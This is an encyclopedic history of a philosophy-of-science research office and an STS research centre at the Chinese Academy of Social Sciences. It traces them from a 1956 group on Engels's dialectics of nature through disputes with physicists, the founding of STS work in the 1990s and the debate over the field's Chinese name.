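# History of the Research Center for Science, Technology and Society at the CASS Institute of Philosophy

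## What are the centre and the research office, and where do they sit in CASS?

The Research Center for Science, Technology and Society (the centre) and the research office for the philosophy of science and technology (the office) are two research bodies of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy in Beijing. The office is a standing section of the academy's Institute of Philosophy and dates back to a group that began studying Engels's dialectics of nature in 1956. The centre dates from the early 1990s and is almost certainly one of the academy's "non-physical" research centres, a Chinese category for bodies that have a name, a director and a programme of work but are not standing departments.

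Duan Weiwen, a philosopher who writes on big data and AI, has headed both the centre and the research office, so readers of Chinese work on the ethics of AI are likely to see the two listed together as his titles. Both posts appear in *Weiwen Duan*, the Berggruen Institute's biography of him. He was a 2020–2021 fellow of the institute's China Center.

### The academy

CASS grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the country's natural-science academy. CAS had a Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences from 1955, which became a separate academy in May 1977, according to the profile of CASS on South-South Galaxy, a United Nations platform for cooperation among developing countries. The department had fourteen research units by then. Yang (2024), in *National Humanities and Social Sciences Organizations and Institutions*, lists philosophy among them, along with economics, archaeology,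 law, world religions and several branches of history. The Institute of Philosophy is thus older than CASS, and until 1977 it was part of the same academy as China's physicists and biologists, which is where the group of 1956 started work.

Between 1977 and 1981 the new academy added sixteen research and publishing units, including institutes of sociology, journalism and American studies, and absorbed three institutes that studied foreign regions. Institutes of political science, Taiwan studies and quantitative economics followed. None of the institutes Yang names focuses mainly on the social study of science, which may help explain why CASS did that work in a philosophy office and a centre.

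CASS has the rank of a ministry. The World Economic Forum's profile *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)* describes it as affiliated with the State Council, China's central government.

Counts of CASS's institutes and research centres differ widely. South-South Galaxy gives six academic divisions (one of them for philosophy and literature), 41 research institutes and 173 non-physical research centres, with about 4,000 full-time employees. Yang gives 31 institutes and 45 research centres, with a staff of over 4,200. Yang's figures were published in 2024 but probably date from earlier, because running totals of publications can only rise and Yang's are much lower. Yang credits CASS with 4,293 books and 54,517 papers since its founding, while South-South Galaxy credits it with 14,300 academic works and 160,200 papers. On the higher count, CASS has about four non-physical centres for every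 institute, so a centre of this kind is not unusual there.

Researchers at CASS work both alone and in interdisciplinary project groups. Yang explains that the academy considers the needs of the state and the development of each discipline when choosing projects, and that government departments also commission research from it. Outside money can come from the National Social Science Fund of China. A national office manages that fund on behalf of a leading group that the Communist Party's Central Committee set up in January 2018.

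The Institute of Philosophy covers far more than science. Its director, Zhang Zhiqiang, works on Chinese philosophy and Chinese Buddhism and edits the journal *Philosophical Research*, according to the World Humanities Report's *ZHANG Zhiqiang*. The Institute divides its staff among research offices by subject. One is the office for the philosophy of science and technology. Another is the office for Oriental philosophy, which dates from 1984 according to *Institute of Philosophy, Department of Oriental Philosophy*, an entry in a directory kept by Nichibunken, a research centre in Kyoto.

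### How an office differs from a centre

A research office (研究室, *yanjiushi*, literally "research room") is the ordinary working unit of a CASS institute. Its members hold posts in the institute, and they apply for research projects and carry them out. A single office can draw on national, academy and institute funds at the same time. For example, the Marxism Research Network, an unofficial English translation of web pages from CASS's Institute of Marxism Studies, lists the projects of that institute's Philosophy Research Office. One is a key project of the National Social Science Fund on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth through advanced technology. Another belongs to a CASS think tank and concerns digital technology and cultural production, and the institute itself supports a third.

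A non-physical centre (非实体研究中心, *fei shiti yanjiu zhongxin*) is a much lighter structure. Chinese universities use the same category, and some have published their rules for it. East China Normal University's 2019 management rules (*华东师范大学非实体研究机构管理办法*) let such a body carry the university's name but give it no administrative rank, staff posts, budget or premises. Its members have their jobs elsewhere. The university's 2015 rules (*华东师范大学非实体科研机构管理办法*) also exclude full-time posts for research or management, encourage centres to win outside funds, and require the head to be an accomplished scholar already on the university's teaching staff.

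Non-physical centres also differ in purpose. Under Peking University's *北京大学人文社会科学研究机构管理办法* (2020), those in the humanities and social sciences exist to bring together teams from several disciplines around a major theoretical or practical problem, and to promote academic exchange. A new centre must complement existing disciplines and centres without duplicating them, and it needs start-up money. In principle it must also have a host, a department or other standing unit that manages it day to day and is responsible for it. The centre's head looks after its members, funds and activities.

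CASS may apply different rules from East China Normal University's, but the centres it describes look similar. Marxism Research Network's *Introduction to the Research Center for Marxist Economic and Social Development* describes a "non-entity" centre (another translation of the same Chinese term) that CASS founded in March 1995. It has seven researchers and three adjunct researchers and, unlike the bodies in the university's rules, an office address in a CASS building. Its work is to bring together researchers from inside and outside the academy, hold forums, publish the results and advise government departments. Another CASS centre, for the study of atheism, relies on an advisory committee and thirteen specially invited researchers. The Marxism Research Network reports a plan for that centre's "semi-substantialization", apparently a partial step towards becoming a standing body.

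Given these arrangements, it is unsurprising for one scholar to head both an office and a centre. The office directorship is a post within the institute. The centre directorship is a second title, under which the same scholar can invite outsiders, run conferences and seek funding for interdisciplinary work. East China Normal University's 2015 rule even requires a double role, because a centre's head must already have a job at the university. Duan's two titles are therefore poor evidence that the office and the centre have separate staffs or budgets. They also make it hard to credit a book or project to one body or the other unless the author or funder has named it.

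The Institute of Philosophy has at least one similar pair, an office for Oriental philosophy and a centre for Oriental culture. Nichibunken's *Institute of Philosophy, Oriental Culture Research Center* records that the centre dates from 1997.

### The names, and the parent of the centre

English versions of the office's name vary because *yanjiushi* has no settled translation. The Berggruen Institute calls the office the "Department of Philosophy of Science and Technology", while South China University of Technology's *Our Institute Successfully Hosted the Ninth High-Level Forum on Philosophy and Technology* (2026) uses "Research Section for Philosophy of Science and Technology". The office was still active on 29 November 2025, when it held that forum with the university in Guangzhou.

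| | The office | The centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese name | 科技哲学研究室 | 科学技术和社会研究中心 |
| Romanised | *keji zhexue yanjiushi* | *kexue jishu he shehui yanjiu zhongxin* |
| English names | Department of, or Research Section for, Philosophy of Science and Technology | Research Center for Science, Technology and Society |
| Parent body in the full title | CASS Institute of Philosophy (中国社科院哲学所) | CASS (中国社科院) |

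The centre's parent is harder to establish than the office's because its director works in the Institute of Philosophy, but the better evidence assigns it to CASS as a whole. In *科学伦理学及其对我国现代化的作用*, an article on the ethics of science that CASS's own newspaper printed on 20 March 2008, Yin Dengxiang (殷登祥) calls it 我院科学技术和社会研究中心, "our academy's" centre. 院 means the academy, while an institute is a 所. The Berggruen Institute's Chinese biography of Duan makes the same distinction. It includes 哲学所, the Institute of Philosophy, in the office's title, but in the centre's title the centre's name directly follows the academy's.

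The names of other CASS centres also support this. The Institute of Marxism Studies manages four non-physical centres, and the Marxism Research Network lists them all under names that begin "CASS Research Center for" and don't mention an institute. By contrast, Nichibunken's directory includes the Institute of Philosophy in the Oriental Culture Research Center's title.

An institute can manage a centre that belongs to the academy. The centre for Marxist economic and social development, set up in 1995, is an academy-level body under the "delegated management and direct leadership" of the Institute of Marxism Studies, according to the Marxism Research Network. The Institute of Philosophy may well manage the centre for science, technology and society on similar terms. But neither Yin nor the Berggruen Institute names a managing institute, so this is a guess based on the director's other post.

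### Three fields

**Dialectics of nature** (自然辩证法, *ziran bianzhengfa*) is the Marxist study of nature and natural science. It is named after an unfinished manuscript in which Friedrich Engels looked for general laws of change that hold in both nature and human history. According to one of these laws, gradual changes in quantity at some point become a change in kind, as when heated water becomes steam. One question for the field is whether the findings of modern physics and biology support such laws, or whether the laws are loose enough to fit any finding. In China the dialectics of nature became an academic discipline. Liu Dachun argues in *The Rise of the Philosophy of Science and Technology in China* (2023) that its spread there created the conditions for the philosophy of science and technology to become one too.

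**Philosophy of science and technology** (科学技术哲学, *kexue jishu zhexue*) has been the official Chinese name of the successor discipline since the late 1980s. It is wider than what English-speaking universities call philosophy of science. *Philosophy of Science and Technology*, Renmin University of China's description of its department, includes the philosophy of nature, the philosophy of technology, the history of scientific thought and the social study of science. For example, in an article published by Higher Education Press (2025), Liu Dachun considers whether philosophers should defend science as reasonable or criticise science and technology as harmful to the modern world. Liu finds both positions too narrow and, drawing on Marx, recommends a "critical reconsideration" (*shendu*) of science that leaves room for several kinds of value.

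The discipline's practitioners have also written a good deal about it. In *Construction of the Disciplinary, Academic, and Discourse Systems*, Lei (2022), of the CASS Institute of Philosophy, reviews the growth of the discipline's institutions, textbooks and journals and the long discussion of what its subject should be. In *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, Liu Baojie covers only the philosophy of technology and divides its seventy years into five stages. According to Liu Baojie, it has had the institutions of an academic field only in the last forty of those years.

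**Science, technology and society** (STS) is the study of how science and technology shape social life and how social life shapes them. One of its questions is why scientists cheat. Yin traces misconduct to pressure for jobs and promotion, competition for grants and the commercial value of results. Yin rejects the view, reported as common among scientists, that misconduct is a rare aberration which peer review and open publication will correct. If Yin is right, universities need to teach research ethics formally and improve the conditions in which scientists work, as well as catching individual offenders.

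STS can stand for "science and technology studies" or "science, technology and society". *Research on the Theoretical Approach and Independent Construction Paradigm of STS*, by Zhang and Yao, connects the first with a British philosophical tradition that concentrates on the internal development of science, and the second with an American sociological tradition that looks at outside influences. In China, they write, STS began as an area within the dialectics of nature and the philosophy of science and technology. It has since become a branch of a different discipline, the history of science and technology, and a historical approach has joined the philosophical and sociological ones. The centre's name contains the American phrase, but its director's training and main post are in philosophy.

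The ethics of AI belongs to this group of fields because Chinese scholars treat the ethics of science as part of it. Yin counts the ethics of science as a component of STS and as a branch of both the philosophy of science and technology and general ethics. University departments group these fields similarly. Peking University admits doctoral students in the philosophy of science and technology to four areas of research, two of which concern science and society. Another is the ethics and governance of science and technology in the age of AI, which the university runs through its Institute for Artificial Intelligence with a separate quota of places.

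### The other Institute of Philosophy

Beijing has had a second national institute of philosophy with an almost identical name since September 2020. CAS, the natural-science academy, unveiled its own institute on 24 September at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese Academy of Sciences unveils philosophy institute* (2020). Bai Chunli, then president of CAS, said it would concentrate on the philosophical issues of scientific and technological development. The new institute uses the English abbreviation CASIP and presents itself as an alliance of scientists and philosophers that serves national strategic needs.

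CASIP's subjects overlap with those of the office at CASS. It has five centres, for logic and the philosophy of mathematics, the physical sciences, the life sciences, cognitive science and intelligence, and science and values. A paper on the philosophy of AI could plausibly come from either institute. Their Chinese names differ by two characters. The CAS institute is 中国科学院哲学研究所, and the CASS institute is 中国社会科学院哲学研究所, which adds 社会 ("social").

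The CASS institute was part of CAS until 1977, so an affiliation with the philosophy institute of CAS refers to the forerunner of today's CASS institute on a paper from the 1960s, but to CASIP on a recent one. The postal address on a recent paper can help distinguish the two. CASIP is on Yuquan Road in western Beijing, and Nichibunken's entries for the CASS institute give 5 Jianguomennei Street, in the centre of the city.

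## How did the research office grow out of a 1956 group on the dialectics of nature?

The office began on 28 June 1956 as a group of five people, only two of them full-time, in the new Institute of Philosophy of CAS. Yu Guangyuan (于光远), a Communist Party official trained in physics, headed the group. By the 1980s it had become the institute's research office for the dialectics of nature, and it later took the name of the philosophy of science and technology.

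The fullest account is by Xu Liangying (许良英, 2001), a physicist and historian of science who joined the group on its first day. He wrote about it in essays of 1986 and 1987, which were later collected in a book published in Hong Kong. Xu took part in several of the quarrels described below, so his judgements of opponents are less reliable than his dates.

### The founding of the group

Chinese Marxists had been reading Engels's manuscript for decades by then. The first complete translation came out in 1932, and discussion groups in Communist-held areas studied it from 1940, as Liu Dachun records in *The Integration of Scientific and Technological Achievements with Dialectical Thought*. Yu had helped compile an abridged edition for training Party cadres and was one of three translators of a new version in 1955.

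In 1954 the Party leadership of CAS decided to divide the academy into departments on the Soviet model. It brought in Pan Zinian to prepare the department of philosophy and social sciences and, within it, the Institute of Philosophy. Xu, then an editor at CAS, recalls proposing to Pan that the institute include a group for the philosophy of natural science, with Yu as its part-time head. Yu already ran the science section of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Pan agreed. Liu Baojie credits the proposal to Yu and other scholars, which is compatible with Xu's account if Yu took up the idea.

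The group's programme came from the national science plan for 1956–1967. In March 1956, while the government was preparing the plan, Yu called together more than fifty scientists interested in philosophy to plan research on "philosophical problems of mathematics and the natural sciences". Gong Yuzhi (龚育之), from Yu's section, organised the discussions. By mid-May the participants had a draft plan and more than fifty notes on individual topics.

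Yu changed the title at the last stage to "dialectics of nature". Xu objected that the name was partisan and would hamper free research, and they compromised by keeping the old title in brackets after the new one. The new name suggests that Engels had already found the right approach, whereas "philosophical problems" leaves the answers open. The drafters called the name provisional. They chose it because the field directly continued Engels's research, according to a passage that Zhu Shiyong and Fu Yun quote in *试论“自然辩证法”课程的转型与建设* (2014).

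Yu announced the group at a meeting in the Propaganda Department, with himself as head and Gong as secretary. Its full-time members were Xu, who had transferred to the institute that day, and Zhang Nailie, a Peking University graduate. Within a few months it had fifteen or sixteen people. Liu Dachun calls it the first body after 1949 to specialise in academic research on the dialectics of nature.

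### The plan and the journal

The draft plan originally had eight headings. Three covered philosophical problems in mathematics, the physical sciences and the life sciences, and four covered the basic concepts of science, its methods, the classification of the sciences and the history of scientific thought. The last was the criticism of idealism, the view that reality depends on the mind, which Marxist philosophers regarded as the opponent of materialism. This heading set the conclusion before the research was done, which Xu later considered a mistake taken over from Lenin.

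In early July, just before the plan went to the typesetters, Xu noticed that it had nothing on the place of science in society. With Yu's consent, he added a ninth heading, "natural science as a social phenomenon", with eight topics, including the relation of science to production, politics and religion. Xu later compared this heading to STS, so the 1956 plan already included the centre's future subject. He added the heading too late for anyone to write explanatory notes, and he says that it attracted little attention for a long time.

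The group's first job was to edit a bimonthly journal, *自然辩证法研究通讯* (roughly, "Dialectics of Nature Research Bulletin"). The first issue, in October 1956, included the draft plan and 53 of the notes. Liu Baojie counts 515 papers in the journal between then and 1966, with a break from 1960 to 1963. Of these, 77 (about 15 per cent) were on science and technology as such.

Two of the 77 are early works in the Chinese philosophy of technology, both published in 1957 and at most two pages long. Qian Xuesen, a pioneer of the theory of automatic control in engineering, wrote that joining theory to practice is the most important thing in the technical sciences. Engineers often solve complicated problems by association and guesswork, and Qian wanted students of the dialectics of nature to work out how these "unscientific" methods succeed. Chen Changshu asked philosophers to pay as much attention to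 technology as to the theoretical sciences, and to master at least one science or technology themselves.

Xu remembers the first year as fairly free. Yu, who jokingly called his way of running the group "liberalism", encouraged members to think independently and break with Soviet dogma. They often organised or attended lectures by scientists.

But the field was also a tool of government. *Translating STS in China* (Santos, Sharif and Xing, 2023) says that it lent scientific legitimacy to the Party's modernisation programme, and that it gave officials a way to tell "good" science from "bad" and to keep scientists in line with Party ideology. The group was well placed for both uses, since its head and its secretary worked for the Propaganda Department.

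### Xu's expulsion and the politics of the 1960s

In June 1957 the Party turned on people who had accepted its invitation to criticise it. Xu openly opposed this Anti-Rightist Campaign because he thought it broke faith with the public and betrayed Mao's own policy. He became the first "rightist" whom the whole of CAS denounced. He lost his Party membership and his job, went back to his home village in Zhejiang and farmed for twenty years.

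Xu had not been a dissident before this. In 1952 he had checked CAS publications for political errors, and nothing could go to press without his signature. He later called that role an offence against freedom of thought. Even after his expulsion, he believed in Mao until 1974.

He Chengjun and Zhao Zhongli, two other members of the group, also became "rightists", and Yu had to leave the institute. In 1958 the journal ran several articles against rightists in science. In one of them, Gong accused Xu of saying that the Party had killed off scientific research. Xu had written in a 1957 booklet that the label "pseudo-science" had killed off some lines of research. He says he was writing about the Soviet Union's treatment of genetics, cybernetics and mathematical logic.

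These articles belonged to a wider campaign. In *破而不立，欲速不达*, Hu Huakai (2020) identifies three waves of attacks on "bourgeois thought" in the natural sciences, in the early 1950s, in the late 1950s and during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976). The Party's central leadership tried to stop such attacks in 1956 and 1961, with limited success, so the group's freer first year began in one of the calmer periods.

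Work on the dialectics of nature picked up again around 1962, also for political reasons. China's leaders were in dispute with the Soviet Communist Party and wanted China to become the world centre of revolutionary theory. According to Xu, the department of philosophy and social sciences left CAS at this time and came directly under the Propaganda Department. If so, the Institute of Philosophy was in practice separate from the natural scientists some fifteen years before CASS existed. Yu took charge of the group's work again. Much of it was collecting and translating what foreign scientists had written about philosophy and society, especially their "anti-Marxist" remarks. Most of the staff compiled this material, and a select few used it to write criticism.

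Xu was still a farmer when he began publishing again. His paper with Li Baoheng on Einstein's philosophy appeared in the group's journal in 1965. He was also working on a Chinese edition of Einstein's writings, and its first volume came out in 1976 after fourteen years of work.

In 1964 Mao came across a dialogue on elementary particles by the Japanese physicist Shoichi Sakata, in the first issue after the journal's break. He admired it and called in Yu and the physicist Zhou Peiyuan to tell them his own views. Scientists all over China then had to study the dialogue, together with works by Engels and Lenin, and to argue that matter is infinitely divisible. This became the official answer to a question that only experiment can settle. During the Cultural Revolution radicals campaigned against Einstein for eight years, and the leaders later known as the Gang of Four started a journal of their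 own called *Dialectics of Nature*.

### From CAS to CASS

After the fall of the Gang of Four, CAS and other bodies held a meeting in March 1977 to restore the reputation of the field. In his closing speech, Yu said that Marxism is a science to study, not a law to obey or a religion to worship. Two months later, the Institute of Philosophy became part of the new CASS.

In June 1978 Xu joined the CAS Institute for the History of Natural Science instead of returning to the Institute of Philosophy, and from then on he and the office belonged to different academies. The authorities withdrew his rightist label in January 1979.

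The field grew quickly. Deng Xiaoping approved a national society for the dialectics of nature on 2 January 1978, according to Zhang Yunfei's *中国共产党开创自然辩证法事业的历程和成就* (2021), and the society was formally founded in 1981. That year the subject became compulsory for master's students in science and engineering. By the mid-1980s the society had more than 10,000 members. Santos and colleagues find that the field's ties to the Party loosened in these years, as scholars translated Western works and advised on science policy.

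The official definition of the dialectics of nature, however, had become more Marxist. The 1956 plan had placed the field between philosophy and natural science, but a new plan for 1978–1985 made it an important branch of Marxist philosophy, with three parts: the view of nature, the view of science, and method.

### Zha Ruqiang and the physicists

Xu and Zha Ruqiang (查汝强) had a long dispute over how much authority this philosophy should have over science. According to Xu's note on the dispute, in the 1980s Zha headed the institute's research office for the dialectics of nature and was secretary-general of the national society. Zha had earlier worked in the propaganda department of the Party's Beijing committee and become known for an attack on the architect Liang Sicheng. He moved to the institute in the 1960s.

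The quarrel began at a conference in Chengdu in October 1979, over whether the universe could be finite. General relativity allows space to have a finite volume but no edge, just as the surface of a ball has a finite area but no border. Zha thought this contradicted Marxist philosophy. He argued that thought can cross any boundary, and that a finite volume always raises the question of what lies outside it. Xu replied that a space without a boundary has nothing to cross and no outside, and that philosophers had no right to overrule cosmology with ready-made conclusions. Xu had made the same mistake for 28 years. From 1948, against his earlier judgement as a physicist, he accepted the Soviet ideologist Andrei Zhdanov's condemnation of this kind of cosmology as support for religion.

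In 1982 Zha published a paper in *中国社会科学* (Social Sciences in China), arguing that twentieth-century science had enriched the dialectical view of nature through relativity, quantum mechanics, the computer and molecular biology. For example, he wrote that moving bodies become shorter and their processes slow down, and that this reveals an essential dialectical connection between space, time and motion.

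Liu Bing, Wang Zuoyue, Chen Hengliu, Xiong Wei and Zhong Weiguang replied in the same journal in 1986 with *对查汝强同志两篇文章中一些自然科学问题的商榷*, which accused Zha of misunderstanding the science. All five had studied physics and then been Xu's graduate students, so they were qualified to judge the physics but were hardly neutral.

Their first charge was that Zha treated the shortening as absolute, as if it happened to any body simply because it moved. In special relativity it depends on who is measuring. Suppose that a rod has length *L*₀ for an observer at rest beside it. An observer whom the rod passes lengthwise at speed *v* measures

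*L* = *L*₀ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a one-metre rod measures 80 centimetres. An observer travelling with the rod still finds it one metre long, and measures the first observer's rods as short by the same factor. As the critics put it, nobody moves so fast that they find their chest pressed against their back.

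The critics weaken this charge by also quoting Zha as saying that the effects are relative. Zha added that the factor of change is constant, and the critics objected that it varies with *v*. They were right, unless Zha only meant that both observers find the same factor. They also rejected Zha's claim that the changes in space and time "compensate" each other, but relativity contains something similar. Observers in relative motion disagree about the distance Δ*x* and the time Δ*t* between two events, but they all get the same value for *c*²Δ*t*² − Δ*x*². Zha's sentence is too vague to tell whether he meant this.

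Other mistakes are harder to excuse. Zha dated the discovery of the cell to the nineteenth century, confusing it with the later cell theory. Robert Hooke had discovered the cell in 1665. Zha also cited the 230 symmetry types of crystals as evidence that space and time take many forms, although these types only classify arrangements of atoms within ordinary space. He connected electrons directly with human thought because computers run on electrons. The critics pointed out that a computer imitates thinking through the way its parts and programs are organised, and that brains contain electrons anyway.

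This weakens Zha's evidence for the dialectics of nature, though it doesn't refute the view itself. If a philosopher can fit a mistaken account of science to the dialectical view as easily as a correct one, the fit is little evidence that the view is true.

Zha had gone further in 1985, when he proposed a system of forty philosophical categories for nature and wrote that if a hypothesis in cosmology disagreed with his philosophical truths, the hypothesis would need correcting. Xu objected mainly to this claim, because he thought that philosophy could suggest ideas to scientists but could not judge their results. Zha replied that Xu had a system too, a general theory of the history of science called "historical rationalism". Xu answered that his theory described beliefs that guide research and did not lay down laws for nature.

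*中国社会科学* printed Zha's reply to the five but refused their second article. The journal *Philosophical Research* published Zha's answer to Zhong with an editorial note that Xu considered biased, and rejected two responses from Zhong. In January 1987 a political campaign against "bourgeois liberalisation" halted a collection of essays on the field when it was already in proof. The publisher told Xu that his essay was the main reason. Xu still published a reply to Zha later that year.

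This account of the editors' decisions comes only from Xu. Even so, the dispute went very differently from the events of 1957 and 1958. At least once, former students of someone once labeled a "rightist" were able to correct the head of a CASS office in a national journal.

### The change of name

In 1987 the education authorities renamed the discipline "philosophy of science and technology (dialectics of nature)". According to Zhang Yunfei, they wanted to make exchange with foreign scholars easier. The new title reversed the order of the 1956 compromise by putting Engels's phrase in brackets.

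The compulsory course for science students kept the old name, "dialectics of nature", and a national standard of 2009 again put that name first, with "philosophy of science and technology" in brackets. According to Santos and colleagues, the newer field gradually absorbed the older one, a process that ended only with the university reforms of the 1990s and 2000s.

Scholars still disagree about whether the change was good. Zhang Yunfei complains that "escaping" from the dialectics of nature has become fashionable, and wants graduate students to read more Engels. Zhu and Fu argue that the old name stands for both an academic discipline and a political school, and that the political meaning interferes with teaching scientists about theory and method. They would turn the course into one on the philosophy of science and technology.

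It is unclear when the office itself was renamed. It was still the office for the dialectics of nature when Zha headed it in the 1980s, and it had its present name by the time the Berggruen Institute wrote its biography of Duan Weiwen, a Berggruen fellow in 2020–2021. The change of 1987 would have been a natural occasion to rename the office, but it may have happened later. It is also unclear when the original "group" (组, *zu*) became a "research office".

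### The heads before Duan Weiwen

Yu and Zha are the only confirmed heads before Duan. It is unclear who was in charge between them, especially during the Cultural Revolution, or who came directly after Zha.

Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗), Jin Wulun (金吾伦) and Zhu Baowei (朱葆伟) may have been heads or senior members in the later period, but their posts and dates are unconfirmed. Qiu's subject is bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as when doctors may stop treating a dying patient. None of the nine headings in the 1956 plan mentions ethics, so if Qiu did this work in the office, it departed considerably from the original programme. His work is much closer to Duan's later work on the ethics of AI than Zha's writings on cosmology are.

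## When and why was the centre founded, and what did it study?

CASS set up the centre in the early 1990s, probably between 1990 and 1993. The only evidence for this date is one remark in Yin Dengxiang's 2008 article on the ethics of science. The founders and the first director are unknown. Yin is the most likely candidate for both roles, having published two papers on the aims and history of STS in 1994 and described the centre's plans in 2008, but an ordinary member could have done the same. Duan Weiwen is the only confirmed head.

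### Why scholars of the dialectics of nature took up STS

STS entered China in the second half of the 1980s, according to Zhang and Yao. By then the dialectics of nature had drawn mostly on Chinese Marxist debates for thirty years, and its scholars felt pressure to catch up with research abroad. They also hoped that an international field would give their discipline better theory and higher standing, as Santos and colleagues explain.

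STS was already partly familiar to them. *The Social Function of Science* (1939), a Marxist classic by the British scientist J. D. Bernal, already had readers in the Chinese field, so a scholar could take up the social study of science without giving up Marxism. The sociology of science, a neighbouring field, also grew in the 1980s with support from both sociologists and scholars of the dialectics of nature. In *对八十年代中国大陆科学社会学研究的回顾与反思*, Tang Jun credits the field with many results but criticises it for borrowing foreign theories piecemeal and falling short of what the country needed.

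The economic reforms after 1978 raised practical questions that a general theory of nature could not answer. In 1983 Chen Changshu, who had called for a philosophy of technology in 1957, drew up a list of problems for the new field. In the list, which Liu Baojie reprints, Chen asked questions about policy as much as philosophy, such as how a country should balance self-reliance against imported technology, how economic and social conditions hold back technical progress, and how military technology relates to civilian technology. *Reflections on STS in Mainland China*, a historical review in an East Asian STS journal, also connects the reforms with new questions for STS scholars and new chances to take part in what they studied.

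By the time the centre opened, these ideas had also reached the discipline's textbooks. A 1991 textbook by Huang Shunji, Huang Tianshou and Liu Dachun organised the whole philosophy of science and technology around "science, technology and society". Liu Baojie says teaching still follows this pattern.

Two meetings brought Chinese scholars closer to STS abroad at about the same time. In an interview with Xu (2021), *Towards “Sinicization” of STS in China*, Chen Fan, a philosopher of technology at Northeastern University in Shenyang, recalls a Sino-US seminar in 1992. There, the American scholars Carl Mitcham and Stephen Cutcliffe described how the field had developed in the United States. Chen doesn't name the seminar's host, so it is unclear whether CASS was involved. In 1993, the Chinese Society of the Dialectics of Nature held a national symposium in Wuhan, the first to discuss how China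 should engage with the international field.

### Yin Dengxiang's programme

Yin published two papers in philosophy journals in 1994. *论STS及其历史发展* ("On STS and its historical development") traced how science and society had affected each other over time, and its first part came out in August. *试论STS的对象、内容和意义* ("On the object, content and significance of STS") followed in November.

Zhang and Yao summarise the second paper as a criticism of one-way explanations, in which new machines simply change how people work and live. Yin held that society also helps to shape science and technology. For example, a ministry or a firm may decide which of several possible machines engineers develop. This gives ethics a larger role, because people can ask whether such choices are right instead of only adapting to the results. Zhang and Yao connect Yin's argument with the "ethical governance" of technology.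 That phrase is common in Chinese policy today, so it may be their wording rather than Yin's.

Yin published a textbook, *科学、技术与社会概论* ("Introduction to Science, Technology and Society"), with Guangdong Education Press in 2007. The article in CASS's newspaper, published a year later, is the clearest surviving account of the centre's work.

Yin argues in the article that high technology can speed up a society's development or destroy it, so people need ethical norms to guide and restrain its use. Yin divides the ethics of science into theory, application and history. Theory covers the nature and basic concepts of the subject. Application covers dilemmas that arise when scientists do research or others use the results. Some are new, such as those raised by genetic engineering and global warming. Others come from science's growing dependence on business, as when a company's interest in secrecy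 conflicts with the scientific custom of open publication.

The second half of the article is about China's modernisation. Since the 1950s China's leaders had treated science and technology as the key to it, and by 2008 they wanted the country to move from importing technology to inventing its own. Yin thought China still had a long way to go, partly because research and teaching on ethics lagged badly and moral standards among scientists were slipping. Yin argued that institutions and funding would not be enough, because the people who carry out research need "inner" ethical training to do it well. General ethics could not supply this training by itself, since the ethics of science has content of its own.

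Yin's causal claim is partly plausible, because fraud wastes money and misleads other researchers, so a country with less of it should get more from its laboratories. But Yin offers no evidence that weak ethics slowed Chinese innovation, and doesn't compare it with other possible causes such as funding or the quality of schools. The article's two halves also fit together poorly, since the first treats ethics as a restraint on technology and the second treats it as a way to promote the country's technological growth. Yin doesn't discuss what should happen if an ethical rule would slow that growth.

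Presenting ethics as useful to the state had an obvious advantage in a state academy. Yin also places the subject under the guidance of Marxism and expects the subject to enrich the official "core values" of socialism.

According to Yin, the centre had followed foreign work on the ethics of science and technology since its founding and promoted such research in China. Its main project in 2008 was a series of translations, *高科技伦理译丛* ("High-Technology Ethics Translation Series"), which was about to appear. Yin lists seven books, on the ethics of

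- science
- technology
- engineering
- cyberspace
- medicine
- nuclear weapons and energy
- the environment.

At least two are standard American works. The medical title matches Ronald Munson's *Intervention and Reflection*, a collection of cases and readings for students. The environmental one matches Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature*, which argues that every living thing has worth regardless of its usefulness to people. Taylor's view is very different from Yin's case for using ethics to support modernisation, so the series offered Chinese readers more than the centre's own position.

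The centre was also preparing an encyclopedia of the ethics of science and technology. It is unclear whether the encyclopedia came out, which conferences the centre held in these years, or whether it had regular foreign partners. Its members read foreign scholars, as the translations show, but may not have worked with them.

### Tsinghua's institute

Tsinghua University in Beijing opened China's first institute for STS in 1985, several years before CASS set up its centre. The institute grew out of a teaching division for the dialectics of nature that dated from 1978, as Hong recounts in *Keep Disseminating and Robust*. The research office at CASS had similar origins. But Tsinghua's institute taught students, and most of its posts depended on the compulsory course in the dialectics of nature. At 48 hours per class, the course needed at least twelve teachers, and the institute had sixteen at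 its peak.

The institute lost that support in 2011, when the course became an elective for master's students and shrank to 18 hours. In 2016, the government began to distribute money for teaching and research according to the rankings of disciplines. This also hurt the institute, because STS was not an official discipline and had no ranking of its own in which its publications could raise Tsinghua's place. The university closed the institute in the summer of 2018. Two members had already left for the School of Marxism. Of the other thirteen, eight chose the new Department of the History of Science, four went to sociology and one to economics.

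Tsinghua kept a Center of Science, Technology and Society to hold the scattered scholars together. Hong calls this a "virtual" community, and in that way it resembles a non-physical centre at CASS. The low cost of such centres may help explain why the CASS centre outlasted the much better staffed institute, although the two academies also have different funders and rules.

STS continued at Tsinghua. In June 2024 the university and the Harvard-Yenching Institute, an American foundation for Asian scholarship, ran a ten-day course in Beijing for 19 doctoral students and young researchers. *STS in Asia or Asian STS* (Hu, 2025) names Wei Hong, a former member of the institute, as one of the course's two organisers.

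### The dispute over the name

Scholars argued most intensely about the Chinese name of STS between 2000 and 2005. The English abbreviation already had two meanings. Ge Qiuping (2004), in *宏观整合微观分化的科学技术学*, observed that researchers tended to define the field by the discipline they came from. The choice of Chinese name also affects the field's status, because the ending 学 (*xue*), like the English "-ology", usually marks a discipline. The name of the CASS centre only joins three nouns with "and".

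Zeng Guoping, a philosopher at Tsinghua who also directed its STS institute, proposed 科学技术学 (*kexue jishu xue*), a literal rendering of "science and technology studies". Zeng wanted the field to become an independent discipline on the model of the department at Cornell University, so Chinese scholars called the argument the "Cornell debate". Others preferred names that mean "meta-study of science and technology", which they thought would better describe a field concerned with what science and technology are.

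The argument for recognising the field as a discipline was mainly practical. In China the Ministry of Education decides which disciplines exist, and official status brings degree programmes, posts and grants. Scholars without it must apply for money under another heading and defend the legitimacy of their work. Supporters appealed to the Confucian idea of "rectifying names" (正名, *zhengming*), that things go well only when they have their proper names. Ge added an intellectual reason. The sciences were splitting into ever narrower specialities while becoming more closely connected, so Ge thought the history, philosophy and sociology of science should come together to study them as a whole.

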